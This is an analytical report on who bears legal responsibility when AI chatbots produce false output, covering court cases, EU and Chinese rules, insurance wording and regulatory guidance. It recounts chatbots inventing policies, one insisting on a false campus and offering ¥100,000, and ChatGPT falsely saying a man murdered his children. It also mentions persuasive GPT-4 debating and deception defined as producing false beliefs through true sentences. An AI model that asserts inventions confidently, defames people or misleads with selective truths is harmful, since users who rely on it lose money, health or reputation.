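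Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. Rivers called this "a remarkable submission", since the chatbot was "still just a part of Air Canada's website". He also saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of the website against another. He awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees. By his own figures, the damages should have been C$670.88, because he made two addition errors of C$10 each.

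The Air Canada case, the best-known on liability for hallucinations, may not have involved a language model. The tribunal learned almost nothing about why the chatbot was wrong. Air Canada did not say what kind of system it was, and the decision contains neither "hallucination" nor "artificial intelligence". PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026) nevertheless describes the policy as "fabricated" and offers the case as an example of confabulation, which it defines as filling a gap in knowledge with something plausible. There is no evidence that this happened. Moffatt used the chatbot 19 days before the launch of ChatGPT, when many customer-service chatbots still gave prewritten answers. An Air Canada employee later admitted to Moffatt that the reply had used "misleading words" and wrote that the airline had noted the problem so it could update the chatbot. That would fit a prewritten reply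 that somebody had worded badly or forgotten to change.

None of this affected the result. Rivers found a lack of reasonable care without any evidence of how Air Canada had tested or monitored the chatbot. Formally the claim required fault, but in practice the false statement was nearly enough. That helps customers with small claims, who could never afford an expert to examine the software. The customer with the late headphones could make the same argument against the shop, whichever error had produced the wrong date. But the decision gives companies little idea of how much testing would count as reasonable, because Rivers had no evidence of testing to assess.

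*Moffatt* is also a weaker authority than its fame suggests because, as the American Bar Association's Business Law Today points out, it is not a court decision. PYMNTS was still tracing companies' legal exposure to it in July 2026. In its ruling on AI Overviews, which came after *Moffatt*, the Munich court took a similar view of who is responsible for AI-generated text, but that case concerned damage to reputation rather than reliance on a wrong answer.

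Other incidents have ended without a ruling. An AI support bot for Cursor, a programming tool, invented a policy against using the product on several machines. One of the founders wrote on Reddit, "We have no such policy," according to PYMNTS. A customer who had bought a second subscription because of the bot's answer would have had a claim much like Moffatt's. In this case, a language model probably did make up the policy.

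### A chatbot's promise to pay ¥100,000

The cause was much less doubtful in a case heard by the Hangzhou Internet Court. The fullest account is *全国首例生成式AI“幻觉”引发侵权之诉* (2026), a report in the Chinese legal newspaper 浙江法治报. On 29 June 2025 a man asked a general-purpose chatbot about applying to a college and received inaccurate information about one of its campuses. When he objected, the chatbot still said that the campus existed and offered him ¥100,000 if it was wrong. After he gave it the admissions information from the college's website, the chatbot said it had made an error and suggested that he sue at the Hangzhou Internet Court.

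The user sued in July but asked for ¥9,999 rather than the promised sum. The court dismissed the claim, and neither side appealed. Ivy Liang of the law firm Gowling WLG dates the ruling to January 2026, while CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI "Hallucinations"* (2026) dates it to December 2025.

The court gave four reasons why the promise did not bind the company:

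- An AI system is not a legal person, so it cannot make a promise itself or act as a company's messenger, agent or representative.
- The company had not used the model as a tool for setting or communicating its own intentions.
- Neither public understanding nor business custom gave the user good reason to rely on a randomly generated promise.
- The company had never indicated that it would be bound by what the model generated.

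The first reason would apply to any chatbot, but the others depend on how a company uses one. A shop that installs a chatbot to explain its refund terms is using it to communicate those terms, and customers have good reason to believe the answers. The Hangzhou ruling therefore conflicts less with *Moffatt* than it first appears to. Air Canada's chatbot gave information about the airline's own fares, whereas the Chinese company had no connection with the college and no say over its campuses. Rivers also ordered compensation for Moffatt's reliance on the chatbot's answer and did not enforce the answer as a promise.

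### The duties that the Hangzhou court tested

The user would have had an easier case if the court had treated the chatbot as a product, because Chinese law makes producers liable for defects without proof of fault. The court decided that it was a service, partly because China's interim rules describe generative AI as a service. It also reasoned that the chatbot had no single specific use and that there was no workable standard for testing its quality. The court added that the chatbot's answers were not usually highly dangerous and that the company could not sufficiently foresee or control them. It also worried that liability without fault would hold back the AI industry.

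The point about control is the most debatable. A company can't predict each answer, but it decides whether to train the model to abstain, what to retrieve and which subjects to let the chatbot handle. Under this argument, a company with less control over its product would also have a better defence. The point about danger is sound for campus addresses but less so for questions about medicines. Cheng Xiao, a law professor at Tsinghua University who commented on the case in the newspaper, noted that Chinese scholars disagree strongly about which standard should apply.

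Having decided that the user had to prove fault, the court examined three duties:

| Duty | What it requires | What the court found |
|---|---|---|
| Illegal content | Strict screening for harmful or prohibited output | Not at issue |
| Warnings | Conspicuous notice that answers may be inaccurate, with a direct warning at the time where major interests are at stake | Notices on the welcome page, in the user agreement and in the chat window were enough |
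| Reliability | The technical measures that are usual in the industry | The company used retrieval and similar methods |

Cheng explains that a company breaches its duty on illegal content as soon as such content appears, but only has to make a reasonable effort to ensure accuracy. Liang summarises Chinese courts' approach as "strict on illegal content and transparency, pragmatic on accuracy".

The reliability test is easy to meet. Retrieval doesn't prevent many kinds of error, yet in the reported reasoning it was enough that the company used it, and there was no finding on why it had failed to produce the right campus. Using the industry's usual practice as the standard also makes it impossible to identify a weakness that the whole industry shares. The reported reasoning also includes no explanation of why choosing a college did not count as a major interest that called for a specific warning.

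The user would probably also have lost under a stricter test. He said he had missed a chance to apply and had spent money checking the information and suing, but gave no evidence of any loss. The court found that the wrong answer had not materially affected his decision. He had noticed the error, so he could hardly show the kind of reliance that Moffatt proved.

### How the EU will treat software as a product

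The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), by contrast, doesn't require the injured person to prove carelessness. It replaces a 1985 product liability law and covers products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. Software counts as a product, whether it runs on the customer's device or in the cloud, and the developer of an AI system counts as its manufacturer.

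Member states must pass national laws to put this into effect by 9 December, and not all are ready. Januschewsky (2026), in *Neue Produkthaftung*, reported five days before the deadline that the Austrian government had not yet sent a bill to parliament.

The Directive compensates only three kinds of damage:

- death or personal injury, including medically recognised psychological harm
- damage to property, unless the owner uses it only for work
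- loss or corruption of data that the owner does not use for work

Under the Directive, only individuals can claim, and they cannot claim for purely financial loss. If a chatbot tells a patient to take ten times the right dose, its developer could be liable for the hospital bill and the wages the patient lost while ill. Someone who lost their savings because of a chatbot's wrong answer about tax would get nothing. The Directive would not have helped Moffatt or the Hangzhou user either. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) says that a company selling an AI agent under its own brand will likewise be strictly liable for injuries, but not for money the agent loses. It notes that JPMorgan leaves the losses from its AI agent with the client.

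The Directive may also leave a gap because it excludes information from the definition of a product, so its rules do not apply to the content of an e-book, for example. A developer could argue that a wrong dose in a chatbot's answer is information too. The injured patient could reply that the software generated the dose, and that the Directive's preamble expressly mentions damage that software causes "through its execution". The patient seems to have the better argument when the model guesses or miscalculates. The developer's argument is stronger if the chatbot accurately repeats an error from a medical website, because the fault is in the content rather than in how the software worked. The type of failure could therefore decide the case, although people commonly call both "hallucination".

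The Directive also spreads responsibility more widely than the Chinese ruling. A hospital that puts its own name on a chatbot can count as the manufacturer, and the developer of the underlying model can be liable as the maker of a defective component. The patient can claim the full amount from either, without first having to settle which of them caused the error. The developer can escape liability by proving that the defect came from the hospital's design or instructions, so the two may well argue about whether the model misread a page or the hospital supplied an old one.

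### What an injured person has to prove

The claimant still has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. With a chatbot this could be very hard, because its answers vary and the records belong to the company. The European Parliament and Council included several rules to help:

1. A claimant who presents a plausible case can ask the court to make the company disclose relevant evidence, which could include logs and test results.
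2. If the company does not comply, the court presumes that the product was defective. It does the same if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm, or obviously malfunctioned in normal use.
3. If proof remains excessively difficult even after disclosure, the claimant has to show only that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely. The court then presumes it.

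The company can try to rebut any of these presumptions. The preamble mentions machine learning as a source of such difficulty and says the claimant need not explain how the AI system works. This should matter a good deal in practice, because even researchers with full access to a model often cannot determine why it gave a particular wrong answer.

A company can also defend itself by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the most advanced knowledge available while the product was under its control. This defence looks weak for hallucinations because the tendency is well known, and every warning that a chatbot "may make mistakes" is evidence that the company knew about it. Proving that an error was unavoidable would not be enough, because the defence depends on whether anyone could have discovered the defect.

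The European Commission proposed a second law, specifically on AI liability, in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes an October 2026 debate in which Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament wanted a new liability law and a centre-right member replied that the EU AI Act was enough. Kim van Sparrentak, a Green, compared AI to a phone charger that explodes in somebody's home. The new Directive already covers software that injures people or damages their homes, so the comparison doesn't show much of a gap. A chatbot that costs somebody their savings would have been a better example, because that loss still falls under each country's ordinary rules on contracts and fault.

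### Whether a known tendency to err is a defect

Under the Directive, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person "is entitled to expect" or that the law requires. The test is what the public at large may expect, not what a particular user expected. Developers can argue that everybody now knows chatbots make mistakes, so nobody is entitled to expect one that doesn't, and a tendency to hallucinate is a limit of the product rather than a defect. The head of the Hangzhou court's cross-border trade division argued similarly in a comment published with the newspaper's report, describing the technology as an aid for writing and finding information, not an authority or a substitute for the user's own decision.

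The developers' argument has some force for a general chatbot, but people who know about a danger do not always have to accept it. A sentence in the manual would not make a car safe if its brakes failed once in every 1,000 stops. The preamble to the Directive addresses both halves of the argument, stating that warnings cannot make "an otherwise defective product safe" and that a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm it causes. The Hangzhou court had treated the unpredictability of the answers as a reason against strict liability, whereas the EU's legislators treated it as a risk that the manufacturer chose to take.

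Courts will most likely judge particular failures in particular uses rather than treat the general tendency to hallucinate as a defect in itself. They have to consider how the company presented the product, how people could foreseeably use it and what its users needed. A novelist's writing assistant that invents a drug dose may be safe enough. A court is much more likely to find a defect in an app sold for checking whether two medicines are safe together, because the Directive requires courts to take into account any failure by a product meant to prevent harm, such as a smoke alarm, to do that job.

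As in defamation, an average hallucination rate would not settle such a case. A claimant would want the company's results for questions about the medicines involved, and evidence of whether the app could have declined to answer. A newer model's lower rate would not by itself prove a defect either, since under the Directive a product is not defective merely because a better one exists.

The Directive's preamble also lets a court find a product defective without examining it if it belongs to the same production series as one already proven defective. Lawmakers were thinking of goods such as medical devices, but everyone who uses one version of a chatbot uses much the same software. If courts apply the idea to models, one successful claim about a dangerous failure could make later claims much easier. Courts might refuse to do so because answers vary so much between conversations.

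### What disclaimers achieve

A warning that answers may be wrong and a contract term that excludes liability are different things, although companies often put both in the same user agreement. Their effect depends on the kind of claim:

| Claim | Warning that answers may be wrong | Contract term excluding liability |
|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation, as in *Moffatt* | May make it unreasonable to rely on the answer | A possible defence, if the company proves the term |
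| Fault, as in Hangzhou | Part of the care that the provider owes its users | Played no part in the reported reasoning |
| Defective product, under the EU Directive | Affects what the public may expect, but cannot make a defective product safe | No effect against the injured person |

Air Canada tried to rely on a term in its conditions of carriage but never gave the tribunal a copy of the relevant part, so *Moffatt* doesn't establish whether such a term would protect an airline. The chatbot's link to the correct policy did not help Air Canada's case. A clear warning beside the answer might have helped, but it would have made the chatbot less useful. Customers ask an airline's chatbot about fares because the airline is the authority on them, and a customer warned that the answer may be wrong has no better place to ask than another part of the same airline.

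The Hangzhou approach gives companies the strongest incentive to warn users, because warning is a duty and a company that fulfils it has most of what it needs for a defence. Liang advises providers to keep dated versions of their warnings so that they can prove what a user saw. However, a company may find it cheaper to add notices than to reduce errors. The court limits this risk by requiring industry-standard technical measures, but how much that helps depends on how demanding the industry's standards are.

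A warning may still reduce the compensation a company owes under the EU rules, because a court can award less if the injured person was also at fault. A company could argue, for example, that a patient was partly at fault for ignoring an explicit instruction to confirm the dose with a pharmacist. A general warning that the system can make mistakes would probably not be enough.

Disclaimers are most useful to companies that supply AI to other businesses. According to Cybersecurity Law & Strategy's *When AI Gets It Wrong* (2026), many suppliers' contracts disclaim accuracy and limit liability, so the business that uses the tool often bears the full cost of an error. In one of its examples, a company's AI tool summarises a contract as requiring both sides to cover each other's losses, when only one side has to. If the company signs without reading the clause, it probably has nobody to sue. A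 business that deploys a chatbot can also be liable to its customer for the chatbot's wrong answer and unable to recover the money from the developer.

### How insurers word the risk

A deployer in that position may turn to its insurer, but insurers have begun to exclude AI from ordinary business policies. The exclusions don't use the word "hallucination", so they don't depend on its meaning. PropertyCasualty360 (2025) reproduces three optional clauses from ISO, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, with a proposed start date of 1 January 2026. The broadest, CG 40 47, removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury" (a category that includes defamation) "arising out of 'generative artificial intelligence'". CG 40 48 excludes only personal and advertising injury, and CG 35 08 excludes bodily injury and property damage under a separate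 form for products and completed work.

All three define generative AI as a machine-learning system or model that can "create content or responses". The output doesn't have to be false. If a chatbot gave accurate instructions for using a ladder and a customer fell off, the insurer could still try to rely on the clause. The Legal Intelligencer's *The Continued Rise of Generative AI Exclusions in Commercial Insurance Policies* (2026) explains that courts read "arising out of" broadly, so even a loose causal connection may be enough. Haynes Boone quotes a broader clause from another policy, which excludes claims "in any way involving any actual or alleged use" of generative AI.

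The ISO clauses would make little difference to a claim like Moffatt's, because general liability insurance does not normally pay for purely financial loss. They matter for defamation and physical harm. An American developer that sells in Europe could find that its policy excludes the injuries for which the EU is introducing strict liability.

Financial losses from bad advice usually come under errors and omissions (E&O) insurance, which covers mistakes in professional or technical services. The insurer Chubb accepts that hallucinated advice "may still be an E&O loss". Cyber insurance is less likely to pay, according to the law firm Ropes & Gray, because it usually requires a security incident or data breach, and a chatbot inventing a fact is neither. But the insurer Berkley has introduced an "absolute" AI exclusion for E&O policies. It excludes claims over the use of AI to create content,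 and over a policyholder's failure to notice that somebody else's content came from AI.

Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (July 2026) reported growing interest in these exclusions, but the ISO executive it interviewed did not know how many insurers had adopted them, and no leading case had tested them. Older policies that do not mention AI may cover it by default, which the industry calls "silent" cover. Alana McMullin, an insurance disputes lawyer, expects most kinds of policy to include some form of exclusion before long, although some insurers may prefer to charge more for the risk.

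Other insurers sell cover specifically for AI errors, and descriptions of that cover use the word "hallucination". Armilla (2025) announced a policy, backed by underwriters at Lloyd's of London, for AI that fails to perform as intended or generates "critical errors, hallucinations or inaccuracies leading to damages". Insurance Business' *Chaucer and Armilla AI launch AI liability insurance* describes hallucinations as "false or misleading outputs" and lists them separately from model drift, a decline in performance over time.

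Because the announcement also lists "inaccuracies", it matters less what counts as a hallucination. If a chatbot repeated an outdated page, the insurer could still argue that the AI had performed as intended and the deployer had supplied the wrong document. The cause of an error also matters in a later Armilla package that combines several policies. Armilla describes one part as covering security breaches and failures of technology services, and another as covering losses driven by AI. If a hacker changed a shop's refund page and the chatbot repeated it, the shop would need to know which part covered the loss.

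Munich Re, a large German reinsurer, offers AI cover that pays when an agreed error statistic crosses a threshold, "regardless of what the underlying reason is", as Berger explains in Risk & Insurance's *6 Questions for Munich Re's Michael Berger*. He told Computer Weekly that Munich Re regards hallucination as an error like those of the other AI systems it has insured since 2018. Under this kind of cover, nobody has to diagnose each failure, but the contract has to specify how to calculate the error rate. GPT-5.2 Thinking's published error rates were 0.8% of the claims it made and 5.8% of its responses, so a policy with a 2% threshold would pay if it measured errors by response but not if it measured them by claim.

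## How regulations and standards name false output

The main laws that apply to false AI output require accuracy or safety and do not rely on the word "hallucination". Their requirements usually cover one kind of system or information, so a company's duties depend on what the output is about and what people use it for. Apart from court guidance, "hallucination" and its substitutes appear mainly in voluntary documents. NIST, the US government's standards institute, calls the problem "confabulation" in its *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024). The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), part of a European code for companies that build general-purpose AI (GPAI) models, uses "hallucinate" in quotation marks.

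| Text | Wording | What it asks for | Binding |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST's guidance on generative AI | "Confabulation" | Tests, source checks, monitoring and records | No |
| EU Code of Practice, safety chapter | "Hallucinate" | Attention to the tendency when developers look for systemic risks | No |
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | "Accuracy" | An appropriate level in high-risk systems | From December 2027 |
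| EU data protection law | "Accurate" | Reasonable steps to correct or erase false personal data | Yes |
| China's Interim Measures | "Accuracy" and "reliability" | Effective measures to improve both | Yes |
| US medical device law | "Safety and effectiveness" | Reasonable assurance of both | Yes, for devices |

### NIST's "confabulation"

NIST defines confabulation as "confidently stated but erroneous or false content" that may mislead or deceive users. Its longer description adds output that diverges from the prompt or other input, or that contradicts something the system generated earlier in the same context. The term therefore covers unfaithful summaries as well as factual errors. Kim and colleagues use the word much more narrowly, for confident errors that no rewording of the question corrects. Two testers using these different definitions could report very different "confabulation rates"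 for the same model.

The one reason NIST gives for avoiding "hallucination" and "fabrication", which it attributes to "some commenters", is that both words suggest software has human characteristics. NIST counts wrongly attributing such characteristics to software as a risk in itself. This reason is unrelated to the causes of errors, and "confabulation" distinguishes between those causes no better than "hallucination" does. If the shop's chatbot confidently gives the wrong refund date, the answer is a confabulation whether the model guessed, misread the policy or repeated last year's page. NIST explains confabulation as a natural result of statistical prediction, which accounts for the guess but not for an answer repeated from an outdated page.

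The first part of the definition covers a chatbot's false claim to be human, as well as invented reasons or citations that seem to support an answer. It does not cover a wrong birthday given after "I'm not sure", because the system does not present the date confidently. The correct "2016" in the election summary is harder to classify because it is unclear whether adding a true fact counts as diverging from the input. NIST notes that users may want images, audio or video with no basis in fact.

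The document suggests just over 200 actions and labels each with the risks it addresses. Eighteen carry the label "Confabulation", including these:

- set minimum standards of performance before approving a system for release
- check the sources and citations in its output, both before release and afterwards
- avoid judging its abilities from narrow or anecdotal tests
- examine whether a metric really measures the concept it is meant to measure
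- record reported errors and near misses
- retrain or withdraw a model that performs outside the organisation's limits

The advice on metrics applies directly to hallucination rates, whose meaning depends heavily on how the tester defines hallucination. But NIST sets no acceptable rate, and the 18 actions do not include having developers train models to abstain or having deployers record the cause of each error.

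Readers who rely on the labels can also miss useful advice. Comparing output with known facts, fact-checking it, and verifying that retrieval data is "grounded" are all labelled "Information Integrity" and not "Confabulation", the word NIST uses in place of "hallucination". A manager who searched for every action labelled "Confabulation" would find the advice on citations but miss the advice on fact-checking.

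HITRUST, a private organisation that certifies information security, gives "confabulation" yet another meaning. It chose the word for its draft AI security certification because it considers confabulation "almost always undesired", whereas it sees hallucination as often a feature of systems that involve chance. HITRUST cites NIST for this distinction, but the passage it quotes is the one about human characteristics, and NIST treats "hallucination" as a colloquial name for confabulation. NIST's remark about creative images is closer to HITRUST's point, but it does not give the desired kind a separate name.

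NIST's document is voluntary, but a court might still consult it when deciding what a careful company would have done.

### Accuracy in high-risk systems

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to reach "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity" and to perform consistently throughout their life. The instructions for each system must state its level of accuracy and the metrics used to measure it. The article does not mention hallucination, and the Act does not define accuracy, so providers have considerable freedom to choose what to measure.

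Suppose a recruitment tool summarises 1,000 job applications in 50 statements each, and ten of the summaries each contain one invented employment gap. The provider could describe the tool as accurate for 99% of applicants or for 99.98% of statements. Both figures would be true, but an employer who saw only the second might not realise that one applicant in 100 had a false gap on their record. Article 15 would require the provider to disclose the metric, much as the Texas settlement requires of Pieces, but would not prescribe which one to use.

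The duty does not apply yet. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) explains that an amending regulation, in force since 27 July 2026, delayed several of the Act's obligations. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates:

- 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in fields such as employment, education, migration and access to essential services
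- 2 August 2028 for systems built into products that already have their own EU safety rules

The original date for the stand-alone systems was 2 August 2026. The law firm CMS attributes the delay to late technical standards and guidance and to the slow creation of national authorities. The lack of standards was an especially serious problem for the duty to achieve an "appropriate level of accuracy", which is hard to enforce without an agreed way to measure it.

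Most chatbots, including one that explains a shop's refund policy, will remain outside Article 15 even after those dates. Li, Yi and Chen (2026), in *Accuracy paradox*, object that the law demands accuracy where regulators are already watching and not where people most need it. They give three examples of important tasks that the Act leaves unclassified: summarising legal documents, evaluating CVs and answering health questions. They are wrong about CVs, because the Act lists software for filtering job applications and evaluating candidates as high-risk. The other two examples are better, although a system that helps a judge interpret the law is high-risk, and so are many medical devices. A general chatbot that a tenant uses to understand a lease probably falls into neither category.

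### The Code of Practice for general-purpose models

The AI Act has separate rules for the general-purpose models that chatbots run on. These rules have applied since 2 August 2025, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) says the European Commission could begin enforcing them on 2 August 2026. Independent experts wrote the Code of Practice to help companies comply. The European Commission describes the code as voluntary and says its safety chapter concerns only the few providers of the most advanced models.

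Those providers have to identify "systemic" risks, meaning risks that come specifically from the most advanced capabilities and could have a significant effect across the EU market. The chapter gives them two lists that matter here. One contains four risks that every signatory must consider:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents
- loss of control over a model
- large-scale cyberattacks
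- harmful manipulation

The other contains possible sources of systemic risk, including a model's "tendency to 'hallucinate', to produce misinformation, or to obscure sources of information". It lists "lack of performance reliability" separately.

Li, Yi and Chen write that this classification omits hallucination. The four specified risks do omit it, but the list of sources includes it. A signatory must therefore consider the tendency to hallucinate when it looks for further risks, but need not treat it as a systemic risk in its own right.

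Ordinary hallucination would be hard to classify as a systemic risk, because small and old models also invent birthdays, so the problem is hardly specific to the most advanced capabilities. It could still contribute to a risk that does qualify. The chapter gives major accidents as an example of a risk to consider, and a false answer about a safety procedure could contribute to one if the operators of several power stations relied on the same advanced model. The preamble to the AI Act supports a fairly broad reading. *Recital 110 Systemic risks of general-purpose AI models*, on ai-act-law.eu, includes "the dissemination of illegal, false, or discriminatory content" among possible systemic risks and names model reliability as one of the influences on them.

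The chapter's glossary has no entry for "hallucinate". The quotation marks around the word may mean that the drafters regarded it as a figure of speech, since they also put "colluding" and "power-seeking" in quotation marks. The glossary does define "deception", as behaviour that systematically produces "false beliefs in others", which does not require a false statement. A model that regularly left out a medicine's main side effect could produce a false belief using only true sentences, and under the Code that might count as deception.

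Li, Yi and Chen also object to how the Act decides which models pose systemic risk. The Act presumes that a model does if its training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, although the Commission can designate others. This is a poor test for hallucination, because a smaller model may be more likely to give false answers than a large one. The test makes more sense for risks such as cyberattacks, which tend to grow with a model's abilities.

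### False statements as inaccurate personal data

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already lets people challenge false AI output about themselves. Article 5(1)(d) requires personal data to be accurate and, where necessary, up to date, and requires companies to take every reasonable step to correct or erase data that is not. Article 16 gives people the right to have errors corrected. They can complain to a regulator without proving that anyone else read the statement, that it damaged their reputation or that an employee was careless. The main limit is that the statement must be about an identifiable living person, so the law does not cover false output about a refund policy.

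The Vienna-based privacy group noyb has tested these rules in complaints against OpenAI. The first, filed with the Austrian data protection authority in 2024, concerned a public figure whose date of birth ChatGPT repeatedly got wrong. According to noyb's *ChatGPT provides false information about people, and OpenAI can't correct it*, OpenAI acknowledged that it could not correct the information and replied that factual accuracy in language models "remains an area of active research". Although this is a real technical problem, the GDPR has no exemption for it.

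The second complaint involves a much more harmful falsehood. When Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian, asked ChatGPT what it could tell him about himself, it answered that he had murdered two of his children and tried to murder a third. He has no such criminal record. Irish Legal News' *GDPR complaint after ChatGPT accuses man of murdering children* reports that the story included the real number and sex of his children and the name of his home town, which would have made the rest more believable to anyone who knew him.

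Holmen would have difficulty with an American defamation suit if he was the only person who saw the answer, but he can still complain under the GDPR. noyb (2025) filed the complaint in Norway on 20 March 2025 and asked the authority to order OpenAI to delete the output and adjust the model. The Irish Data Protection Commission later took over as lead authority. The complaint was still pending in late November 2026.

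Other regulators have given general guidance in the meantime. Li, Yi and Chen describe several examples:

- The UK's Information Commissioner's Office consulted on the accuracy of both training data and output.
- Sweden's authority recommends retrieval, confidence thresholds and human review as ways to meet the accuracy principle.
- The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees EU institutions, advises them to check their training data and also to keep control over what a model generates from it.

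A task force of EU data protection authorities concluded in its May 2024 report on ChatGPT that warning users about made-up answers is useful but does not satisfy the accuracy principle. It also concluded that a company cannot excuse a breach by arguing that compliance is technically impossible. This position is much stricter than that of the Hangzhou court, which accepted clear warnings and the industry's usual precautions as enough.

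Li, Yi and Chen doubt that checking the training data will achieve much, because a model can generate false statements from accurate text. Mathematical work by Kalai and colleagues supports this doubt, since it predicts errors even when the training text has none.

### What it would take to correct a model

Correcting a date of birth in an ordinary database means changing one entry, but a language model has no such entry. DeepSeek gave three different birthdays for Adam Kalai in three tries, so there was no consistent false date to correct. Li, Yi and Chen make the same point about the right to correction, which depends on someone being able to trace the error to a particular piece of data.

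OpenAI has usually responded by offering to block answers to certain prompts, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Norway* (2025). In Holmen's case it also updated the model, and Law Society of Ireland's *ChatGPT faces lawsuit over false murder claim* reports that this corrected the false claim. noyb replies that the falsehood may remain in the training data and that nobody can be sure of erasing it without retraining the whole model. It adds that OpenAI does not let people see what its systems hold about them, although the GDPR also requires this access.

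Whether retraining would help depends on where the falsehood came from:

| Correction | What it can fix | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Blocking answers about a name | Any false statement about the person in those answers | No true information either, and other people with the name may disappear too |
| Searching the web before answering | A guess or an outdated fact, if a good page exists | Errors on the page, misread pages, and answers given without a search |
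| Training the model on the right answer | The false answer to similar questions | The same falsehood under different wording |
| Removing a falsehood from the training text and retraining | An error that the model learned from that text | An error that the model made up |

If ChatGPT invented the murders, there may never have been a false record to remove. noyb's worry about the training data would then apply mainly to copies of the story added later, for example from users' conversations about it. Deleting the original conversation is easy but does little to prevent similar answers. Of the remedies noyb requests, adjusting the model seems the more useful, provided OpenAI tests many ways of asking about Holmen.

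Data protection authorities have also disagreed about whether a model itself contains personal data. Hamburg's authority argued in July 2024 that it does not, and that people's rights therefore apply to a system's inputs and outputs. In December 2024 the European Data Protection Board, which brings the national authorities together, concluded that a model trained on personal data is not always anonymous and that regulators must examine each case. If Hamburg's view is right, a filter that reliably blocks a false answer about someone could be a full remedy, but if a model does contain personal data, that person might be able to demand changes to the model itself.

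In both cases, the law requires every "reasonable" step rather than perfection, and what is reasonable depends partly on the purpose of the data. A chatbot that answers questions about real people needs to be accurate about them, but there is nothing to correct when a novelist's chatbot invents a past for a fictional detective. For obscure people, the best remedy may be for the model to answer "I don't know", which Kalai and colleagues recommend for other reasons. That answer contains no false personal data and, unlike a block on one name, protects people who have never complained.

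### China's duty to improve accuracy

China's Interim Measures for generative AI services, in force since August 2023, do not mention hallucination. Article 4 requires providers to take effective measures to make generated content more accurate and reliable. It also prohibits "false and harmful information" that other laws forbid. Article 7 requires providers to take effective steps to improve the truthfulness and accuracy of their training data.

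The draft regulators published in April 2023 was much stricter. It required generated content to be true and accurate, which no provider could have achieved for every answer. The final text regulates the provider's efforts instead, and the Hangzhou court took the same approach to the chatbot's wrong answer about a college.

The two rules in Article 4 can impose very different duties for the same kind of failure. If a model invents a college campus, the provider has to take reasonable measures to improve accuracy. If it invents a bank collapse, the output might count as false information that endangers public order, and the provider would then have to stop generating it, correct the model and report to the authorities. The provider's duties depend more on the subject of the falsehood and its possible effects than on how the model produced it.

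### Medical devices and the pending American bills

US law treats software as a medical device if its maker intends it for diagnosing or treating disease, with several exceptions. The legal standard for devices is a reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness, so the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can act against a device that gives dangerous answers without needing a definition of hallucination.

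FDA officials do use the word when they explain the risk. In October 2024, Haider Warraich, Troy Tazbaz and Robert Califf, then the agency's commissioner, warned in the medical journal *JAMA* that even software for summarising medical notes can hallucinate or include diagnoses that nobody discussed during the visit. "Hallucinate" works well enough there because the example makes the error clear. To decide whether to approve such software, the agency would need to know how often the error occurs and whether a doctor would notice it.

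Whether medical software is regulated as a device depends largely on what its maker says it is for. In 2016, Congress excluded some administrative software from the definition of a device, along with some tools whose recommendations a doctor can independently check. An invented diagnosis could therefore raise a question of device safety in one product and only a question of honest advertising in another, even if the harm to the patient were the same. Texas treated Pieces' summaries as an advertising matter.

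*Beyond Accuracy* (Li, Yi and Chen, 2025), a working paper comparing the EU with the United States, calls the American rules a "fragmented patchwork" without coherent safeguards against harm from hallucination. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, 2026) describes the three major proposals in Congress for regulating the most advanced AI. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. They focus on dangerous capabilities rather than everyday errors, and none was law in early December 2026.

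A discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act could affect who pays for false output, because it would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. Companies that call a false statement a hallucination usually mean that nobody intended it. That explanation can help the defence in a defamation suit, but under the draft it might help establish the claim.

The bill's reach would depend on the meanings of "action" and "third party". An agent that sends a false fraud report to somebody's bank has clearly acted, but a court might not regard a chatbot's answer to a question as an "action". A person defamed by the answer is a third party, but a customer who relies on a wrong refund date from a shop's chatbot is the user and would probably gain nothing. If the bill advances, these definitions will matter far more to the victims of false output than whether it uses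 the word "hallucination".

### Answers that mislead without being false

All these accuracy duties may share a weakness, because an answer can mislead people without containing an error. Li, Yi and Chen build their article on this point, arguing that regulators and developers treat accuracy as the cure for hallucination, while a more accurate system can do new kinds of harm because users trust it more and check it less. They call this the "accuracy paradox", and they want regulators to look at persuasion, hidden uncertainty and the loss of diverse views as well as accuracy.

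A calculation shows when the paradox would occur. Suppose a system gives 1,000 answers, users check some of them at random, and checking a wrong answer always reveals the error.

| | Wrong answers | Share of answers checked | Errors that users miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original system | 100 | 80% | 20 |
| More accurate, much less checking | 50 | 20% | 40 |
| Far more accurate, much less checking | 10 | 20% | 8 |

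In the second row, the model makes half as many errors, but twice as many get past users because they check much less carefully. In the third row, the model improves enough to outweigh the drop in checking. The paradox is therefore possible but not inevitable, and measuring it requires data on users' behaviour as well as the model's error rate. None of the accuracy duties in the AI Act, the GDPR or China's measures expressly requires that comparison.

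The experiments that Li, Yi and Chen cite also don't show that improving accuracy causes harm, because none of them compared a more accurate model with a less accurate one. In one, GPT-4 was more persuasive than human debaters in 64.4% of cases when it had personal details about its opponents. In another, with 54 participants, people who wrote with an AI assistant showed less brain connectivity and felt less ownership of their work. In a third, 293 writers wrote stories, and those who had AI help produced more similar ones. These results are reasons to worry about persuasive and widely used AI.

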